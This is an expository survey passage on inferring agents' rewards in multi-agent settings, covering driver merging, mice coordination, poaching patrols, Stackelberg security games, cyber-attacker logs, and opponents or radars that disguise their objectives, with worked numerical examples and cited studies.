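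An agent's level can affect its behaviour as much as its reward does. A level-0 attacker with payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5 would ignore the guard and strike A 88 per cent of the time. If the guard's losses match the attacker's gains, a level-1 guard who expects this would protect A about 95 per cent of the time. A level-2 attacker with the same payoffs who expects that guard would strike A only 22 per cent of the time.

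Tian and colleagues applied their method to recordings of real drivers merging where a lane ends. They fitted their model to 30 interactions between pairs of drivers, then used it to simulate 15 others. The simulated drivers made the right decision about whether to yield 93 per cent of the time. The figure was 73 per cent for a model in which everyone reasons one step deep, and 60 per cent for a model that assigned one driver to lead and the other to follow. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 15 test interactions, but their model's paths were also much closer to the real ones.

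The three models led to different conclusions about what the drivers wanted. Tian and colleagues' model implied that merging drivers balanced progress, comfort and safety, while drivers already in the lane cared more about progress and comfort. The one-step model implied that both groups cared mainly about safety and comfort. Tian and colleagues think their result fits experience better, since drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to others. However, they had no independent measure of what these drivers valued. They also assumed that a driver's level stays the same throughout an interaction, although some drivers in the recordings seemed to compete for dominance at the start.

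### Averaging over what the others might do

More recent methods use the fact that an agent must choose without seeing the others' choices. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, March 2025) introduced marginalised Q-learning. For each agent, the method learns the value of every action averaged over the other agents' likely actions, and assumes that the agent chooses by softmax among these averages.

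One of their test games shows why the average matters. Two agents collect gems on a grid. A gem of an agent's own colour is worth 1 to that agent, and a purple gem is worth 6 to each of them, but only if both are standing on purple gems at the same time. An agent choosing between the two kinds would do better with its own gem if it thought its partner had less than a one in six chance of turning up. An observer who ignored the partner could conclude that the agent doesn't value purple gems.

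Haynam and colleagues also tested their method on the cooking game *Overcooked* and on an intersection with four cars. The table shows the average reward the learned policies earned. The figures for the gem game are per agent.

| Method | Gems | *Overcooked* | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated expert | 14.4 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Marginalised Q-learning | 13.1 | 13.2 | 1.71 |
| A single-agent method extended to joint actions | 11.5 | 8.5 | 0.31 |
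| Yu and colleagues' method | 2.0 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| Behaviour cloning | about 4.5 | 0.01 | −0.14 |

The inferred rewards also had between 3 and 300 times less squared error than those from the other methods. This is a good result, but all the demonstrators were computer programs, which Haynam and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The method also has the limitation that Freihaut and Ramponi describe, because its equations determine only the average reward for each action. Anything more specific has to come from the neural network.

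The ranking also depends on the task. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a new method and compared it with both of these. Marginalised Q-learning again did much better than Yu and colleagues' method at collecting gems. But when two agents had to spread out to cover two landmarks, marginalised Q-learning scored −28.1, while Yu and colleagues' method scored −22.1 and the expert scored −21.6. The new method came closest to the expert in both games.

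### Leaders and followers among mice

Zhang and colleagues developed their method for animals, which are hard to study with methods that need a simulator because biologists usually have a fixed set of recordings and can't make a pair of mice follow a new policy. The method uses the recordings to estimate how much of each feature an animal can expect to accumulate after a given movement, averaged over what its partner is likely to do. It then adjusts each animal's own feature weights so that the movements the animal made score higher than the available alternatives. It assumes that each animal's expectations match how its partner actually behaved.

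Zhang and colleagues applied it to pairs of mice that received a reward only if both went to the same zone of an arena. During training, one mouse in each pair came to lead and the other to follow. Because a mouse might care about almost anything in the arena, they considered only reward functions based on three features: the mouse's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them.

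The leader's inferred reward depended mainly on its own location, while the follower's depended more on being near its partner. Across five pairs, at one short distance, followers valued closeness more than leaders did ($p = 0.026$). A single-agent method would have treated the partner as a moving part of the arena, but this one infers a separate reward for each animal, which biologists could compare with recordings from that animal's brain.

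Five pairs is a small sample, and the inferred rewards may partly restate the behaviour. A follower is defined as a mouse that stays near its partner, so a reward for closeness describes the behaviour that defines it. The follower may want only the food or water, and stay close because it has learned that the leader usually heads for the right zone. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the rewards they inferred are compatible with the behaviour, and they would like future methods to infer the animals' expectations as well.

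An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing what the partner does, just as the guard changed $q$. If the follower could get its reward alone in a zone it already knew, while its partner wandered elsewhere, a mouse that wanted the reward should go to the zone, while one that wanted company should stay with its partner. The follower would first need time to learn the new arrangement, because a mouse that still expected to need its partner would follow it even if it wanted only the reward.

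## Using an opponent's inferred objective, and opponents who disguise it

An opponent often has a reason to hide what it wants, unlike a mouse that follows its partner. But in some contests everyone already knows the payoffs, so there is nothing to hide. For example, both chess players want to win, and everyone at a poker table wants chips.

A poker player can't see the opponent's cards or strategy, so programs that model poker opponents predict their actions. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player with a worthless hand bets 50. The bluff gains 100 if the opponent folds and loses 50 otherwise, so it is profitable on average if the opponent folds more than a third of the time. The player therefore needs a record of how often the opponent has folded in similar hands, and a reward function inferred from those hands would add only that the opponent wants to win chips.

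In a negotiation, neither side knows the other's payoffs. A buyer who turns down delivery in June for £110 and accepts delivery in July for £100 values the earlier date at less than £10 extra. The seller can use that figure to design offers the buyer has never seen. Payoffs are also unknown in traffic, where drivers differ in how much they mind slowing down for others, and in security, where smugglers don't reveal what each target is worth to them.

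### When the patrols move

An invented park has three areas. A poacher's payoff in each area is the value of its animals minus four times the chance of meeting a patrol, and poachers choose among the areas by softmax over these payoffs.

| Area | Value of animals | Chance of a patrol last season | Share of poaching last season | Chance of a patrol this season | Forecast from payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
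| North | 4 | 50% | 42% | 50% | 42% |
| East | 3 | 25% | 42% | 50% | 16% |
| South | 2 | 25% | 16% | 0% | 42% |

Rangers who relied on last season's frequencies would move the southern patrols to the east, where they had found more snares. Poaching in the south would then nearly triple. The frequencies were accurate, but they reflected how poachers responded to the old patrols.

Real poachers respond in this way. *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) reports that more patrolling reduced later poaching, but poachers moved towards nearby areas. Deterrence matters because rangers rarely catch anyone and remove only an estimated 10 per cent of snares. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) likewise found, in data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, that past patrols made poaching less likely in the area they covered and more likely in neighbouring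 areas.

Neither result required inferring what poachers want. Both came from models that relate poaching to past patrols, which can be enough if future patrols resemble past ones. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) used parks in Uganda and Cambodia to test a system that predicts where poaching will occur. During five months in Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park, rangers found poaching activity in 38 of the map's cells. Nobody had told them which areas the system rated as risky, but they spent more effort in those areas. A simple count of what they found would therefore make the predictions look more accurate than they were, and the rangers may already have known much of what the system had learned.

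### Committing first

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, which can be a random mixture of actions, and a follower sees that strategy before choosing how to respond. In a security game, the defender leads by deciding how often to guard each target. The attacker knows these probabilities, perhaps from weeks of watching, but not where the guards will be on a particular day.

*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) mentions a system of this kind that placed checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport. The paper uses a small game to show why committing first helps. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

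| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader does better with up whatever the follower does, so the follower plays left and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to down, the follower prefers right and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to playing each action half the time, the follower is indifferent, and if it breaks the tie in the leader's favour by playing right, the leader averages 3.5.

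To find that mixture, the leader has to know when the follower will switch. A leader who didn't know the follower's payoffs could try one mixture, see the response and halve the range that contains the switching point. Repeating this ten times would locate the point to within about a thousandth. It is safer to play down slightly too often than too rarely, because playing it only 49 per cent of the time would make the follower choose left and leave the leader with a payoff of about 1.5.

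Letchford and colleagues extended this search to larger games. The follower's responses divide the leader's possible mixtures into regions, one for each response, with flat boundaries between them. Their algorithm tries random mixtures until it has found a point in every region of reasonable size, then locates the boundaries by repeated halving. The number of trials grows no faster than

$$F k \log k + d k^2 L$$

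where $d$ and $k$ are the numbers of actions available to the leader and the follower, and $L$ is the number of binary digits of precision. $F$ is 1 divided by the smallest region's share of all the mixtures. If that region takes up a millionth of the space, $F$ is a million.

The large number of actions available to the leader is a problem in security games. If 20 patrol teams each choose between two separate sites, there are about a million ways to deploy them. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, noticed that the attacker cares only about how likely each site is to be guarded, which 40 numbers can describe. They proved that the number of observations needed grows roughly as the 6.5th power of the number of targets. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, reduced the power to 3. Doubling the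 number of targets multiplies the first bound by about 90 and the second by 8.

Even if the number of attacks needed for learning grows only as the cube of the number of targets, it is large. Ten targets cubed is 1,000, before allowing for precision. Blum and colleagues concede that learning this way is questionable against terrorists, but consider it reasonable for routine work against smugglers.

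Peng and colleagues also proved that in Stackelberg games without the structure of security games, the number of observations can grow exponentially. Their method assumed that the leader could decide how the follower breaks ties. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) removed this and other assumptions, but the number of observations can still grow exponentially.

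### What an imperfect attacker gives away

These bounds are large because a perfectly rational attacker reveals only which target is best. An attacker who chooses by softmax, like the one in the guard example, also reveals how the targets compare.

Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, proved that three sufficiently different patrol patterns are then enough for any number of targets, given enough attacks under each pattern. In the park, if the payoff in each of the three areas changes linearly with the chance of a patrol, each line takes two numbers, making six in all. One of these is arbitrary, because raising every payoff equally changes no choice, so five are unknown. Each patrol pattern provides two independent log-odds, so two patterns give only four equations, and a third pattern is needed to find all five unknowns.

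The rangers could then forecast poaching under any pattern, including ones they had never tried. They could also use old records, whereas algorithms that search for boundaries have to choose each new pattern themselves. Haghtalab and colleagues warn that such algorithms may try very poor patterns, which could cause catastrophic losses.

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to Stackelberg games in general, where the leader needs as many different mixtures as it has actions. In one example of why seemingly irrelevant payoffs can matter, the follower has a good action worth 1 and a bad one worth 0.9, whatever the leader does.

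| Leader's plan | If the follower takes the good action | If the follower takes the bad action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 1.1 | −99 |
| Plan Y | 0.9 | 100 |

Against a perfect follower, plan X is better. But with the choice noise found in the experiments that Wu, Fang and colleagues cite, a person in the follower's place would take the bad action about 32 per cent of the time. Plan X would then average about −31 and plan Y about 32. The leader can discover this danger only by learning how close in value the two actions are to the follower.

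### Intruders in a computer's logs

Network defenders often discover an attack long after it began, when only logs remain. In *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shinde and Doshi (2025) asked whether an attacker's preferences can be inferred from such logs. Attackers constantly change their tools, so preferences that stay the same might help investigators recognise the same group again.

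They used six attacks from a public dataset produced for the American defence research agency DARPA, in which security testers had played the part of skilled intruders. From the logs, they traced which programs, files and network connections had affected one another, and matched the patterns to eight kinds of action, such as gaining access, downloading a tool and deleting evidence. The reward was a weighted sum of six features:

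- discoverability, for actions that leave evidence, such as downloading a tool
- attributability, for actions that help to identify the attacker, such as contacting a control server
- sophistication, for advanced techniques
- impact, for actions that could do serious damage
- evasion, for deleting evidence
- duration, for staying in the system

They inferred the weights once with Bayesian IRL and once with another method. The table shows the features that Bayesian IRL weighted most heavily, and how closely the two methods agreed on the order of all six features (1 is perfect agreement).

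| Attack | Actions | Features with the highest weights | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS-1 | 18 | All except duration | 0.94 |
| CADETS-2 | 7 | Attributability, discoverability | 0.82 |
| CADETS-3 | 55 | Attributability, impact, evasion, discoverability | 0.94 |
| CADETS-4 | 17 | Attributability, discoverability, impact | 0.77 |
| THEIA-1 | 12 | Attributability, discoverability, impact | 0.94 |
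| THEIA-2 | 11 | Evasion, discoverability, attributability, impact | 0.94 |

All six attackers probably put up with the risk of being discovered and identified because they needed tools and a link to their control server. Taken literally, the inferred rewards imply that they liked being discovered and identified. This is because the reward has no separate feature for reaching the attacker's final goal, so the method treats necessary steps as things the attacker enjoys.

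Inferring a reward function from behaviour can also make inability look like dislike. In CADETS-2, the attacker didn't gain higher privileges or delete the downloaded file, and the inferred weights for impact and evasion were negative. An attacker who wanted to do both but didn't know how would have left the same log.

Shinde and Doshi report that the inferred preferences match the features each attack displayed. This is weak support, because they inferred the weights from the same actions that define the features. They also compared the value of each real attack with that of attacks simulated from the inferred reward. The average gap for Bayesian IRL was between 1.2 and 4.4, in units of that reward, and was smaller than the other method's in five cases out of six. But this tests only how well the reward fits the attacks used to infer it. They didn't measure how accurately the rewards predict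 new attacks, and leave such predictions to future work. Testing whether a group's preferences stay the same when its tools change would require several attacks by that group using different tools.

### Selfish and considerate drivers

Most drivers care to some extent about the people around them. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*, described this with a single angle, $\varphi$, which psychologists call social value orientation:

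$$\text{driver's reward} = \cos\varphi \times \text{own payoff} + \sin\varphi \times \text{other driver's payoff}$$

At an angle $\varphi$ of 0 degrees a driver is purely selfish, and at 45 degrees the two payoffs count equally. Suppose letting a car merge lowers a driver's payoff by 2 and raises the other car's by 4. The driver should give way if $4\sin\varphi$ is greater than $2\cos\varphi$, which happens when $\varphi$ is above about 27 degrees. One decision only puts a bound on $\varphi$, but a driver who speeds up, hesitates or leaves a gap provides more evidence every second.

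Schwarting and colleagues estimated the angle from each driver's movements and predicted the cars' paths by finding an equilibrium between them. Including the angle reduced the error in predicted paths by 25 per cent on recordings of real motorway driving. Predicting paths is a better test than fitting past choices, but an accurate prediction doesn't prove that the driver cares about others, because someone who gives way to avoid a scrape can also look considerate.

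Toghi and colleagues (2021) also used the idea to design cars in *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, training simulated cars with rewards that included the interests of human drivers.

In Schwarting and colleagues' simulations of a left turn across traffic, the autonomous car waited when the oncoming driver was selfish and turned when the driver was considerate. That is sensible, but it gives considerate drivers a reason to act selfishly, because a driver who approached the junction a little too fast could make the car wait.

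### Posing as someone else

An opponent who knows that someone is inferring its reward can choose its actions partly to influence what the observer infers. Teachers do this too, but to help the observer. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies attackers who behave exactly as if they had different payoffs.

In one example, a defender can patrol one of two areas and a poacher attacks one. The poacher's payoffs depend on black-market prices, which the poacher knows. The defender knows only that high and ordinary prices are equally likely.

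| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Poacher's payoff with no patrol there, high prices | 3 | 1/3 |
| Poacher's payoff with no patrol there, ordinary prices | 1 | 1 |
| Poacher's payoff on meeting a patrol | −1 | −1 |
| Defender's payoff if the patrol is there | 1 | 0.99 |
| Defender's payoff if it isn't | −1 | −1 |

A defender who knew that prices were high would patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. The poacher would then average zero in either area. Assuming the poacher breaks ties in the defender's favour, he would attack area 1, and the defender would average 0.5. With ordinary prices, the defender would divide the patrols equally, and both sides would average zero.

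Now suppose prices are high but the poacher acts as though they were ordinary. The defender divides the patrols equally, and the poacher attacks area 1 for an average of $(3-1)/2 = 1$. The disguise raises the poacher's average from 0 to 1 and cuts the defender's from 0.5 to 0.

Keeping up the disguise lowers the poacher's payoff if the defender tests for it. When the defender patrols area 1 on 60 per cent of days, a poacher facing high prices gets an average payoff of 0.6 in area 1 and −0.2 in area 2. A poacher facing ordinary prices would choose area 2, so a high-price poacher posing as one must also go there, and loses 0.8 each time. Ten such tests would lose the poacher 8, so the disguise would be worthwhile only if more than eight attacks followed.

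As long as the opponent keeps up the disguise, the wrong reward function fits every attack and correctly predicts the next one. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better inference method will reveal the mistake.

Letchford and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the leader meets a new follower in every round, or one who considers only the present round. The assumption is plausible for a park with many independent poachers, because a poacher who disguised his objective would make the sacrifice alone but share the benefit with the others. It is much less plausible for a single gang or a well-organised group of hackers.

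The attacker doesn't have to copy an existing type either. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020), the follower calculates which false payoffs will make the leader choose the strategy the follower likes best.

Deception can occasionally help both sides. Gan and colleagues give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a follower pretends to enjoy cooperating. The leader then feels safe enough to cooperate, and both end up better off.

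### Radars that hide what they are doing

Engineers have studied a similar problem with radars that adapt to what they are tracking. Such a radar might divide its time between several targets according to how much it gains from watching each one. An enemy aircraft can vary its movements, observe how the radar responds and infer the objective it maximises. To do this, the aircraft uses revealed preference, an idea from economics, to check whether any single objective could explain all the responses. It can then plan countermeasures.

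In *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?* (2022), Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry had the radar choose slightly worse responses so that the enemy's test would often fail to detect an objective. The radar's designer limits how much performance it sacrifices. In their simulations, small departures from the best response were enough to confuse the enemy considerably.

Unlike the poacher, the radar only has to make its own objective hard to infer, not imitate a particular alternative. An observer who treated the departures as ordinary softmax noise could infer the wrong objective, because the radar chooses them to mislead.

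### How a defender can respond

Gan and colleagues' defender can remove the poacher's reason to pretend that prices are ordinary. When the poacher appears to face ordinary prices, the defender patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so a poacher who really faces them prefers area 2. The defender loses only about 0.005 on average in an ordinary season. But a poacher who pretends in a high-price season must now also attack area 2, for an average payoff of about −0.33, when honest behaviour would bring zero.

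Across both kinds of season, this defender averages about 0.25. A defender who ignored the possibility of deception would average zero, as would one who used the best single patrol plan for both seasons. Gan and colleagues prove that the defender can always find a policy that does at least as well as the best single plan and under which the attacker gains nothing by deceiving them. Calculating the best policy is practical with a few possible types of attacker but generally intractable with many.

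This defence assumes that the poacher has to keep pretending. If the poacher could pretend until the patrols were set and then attack area 1, that attack would still be worth about 1. The defender therefore has to keep watching and change the patrols after the first attack that doesn't fit the inferred objective.

Sometimes the defender doesn't need to know which objective the opponent has. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) points out that the leader needs to worry about the follower's type only when no single strategy does well against every type still consistent with the evidence. If one patrol plan worked well at both high and ordinary prices, a poacher would gain little by disguising which prices applied.

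The defender can also look for evidence that the poacher doesn't control. Gan and colleagues suggest using past black-market prices to estimate how likely each kind of season is. Current prices would be even more useful, because a poacher can't make them look ordinary by attacking a different area.
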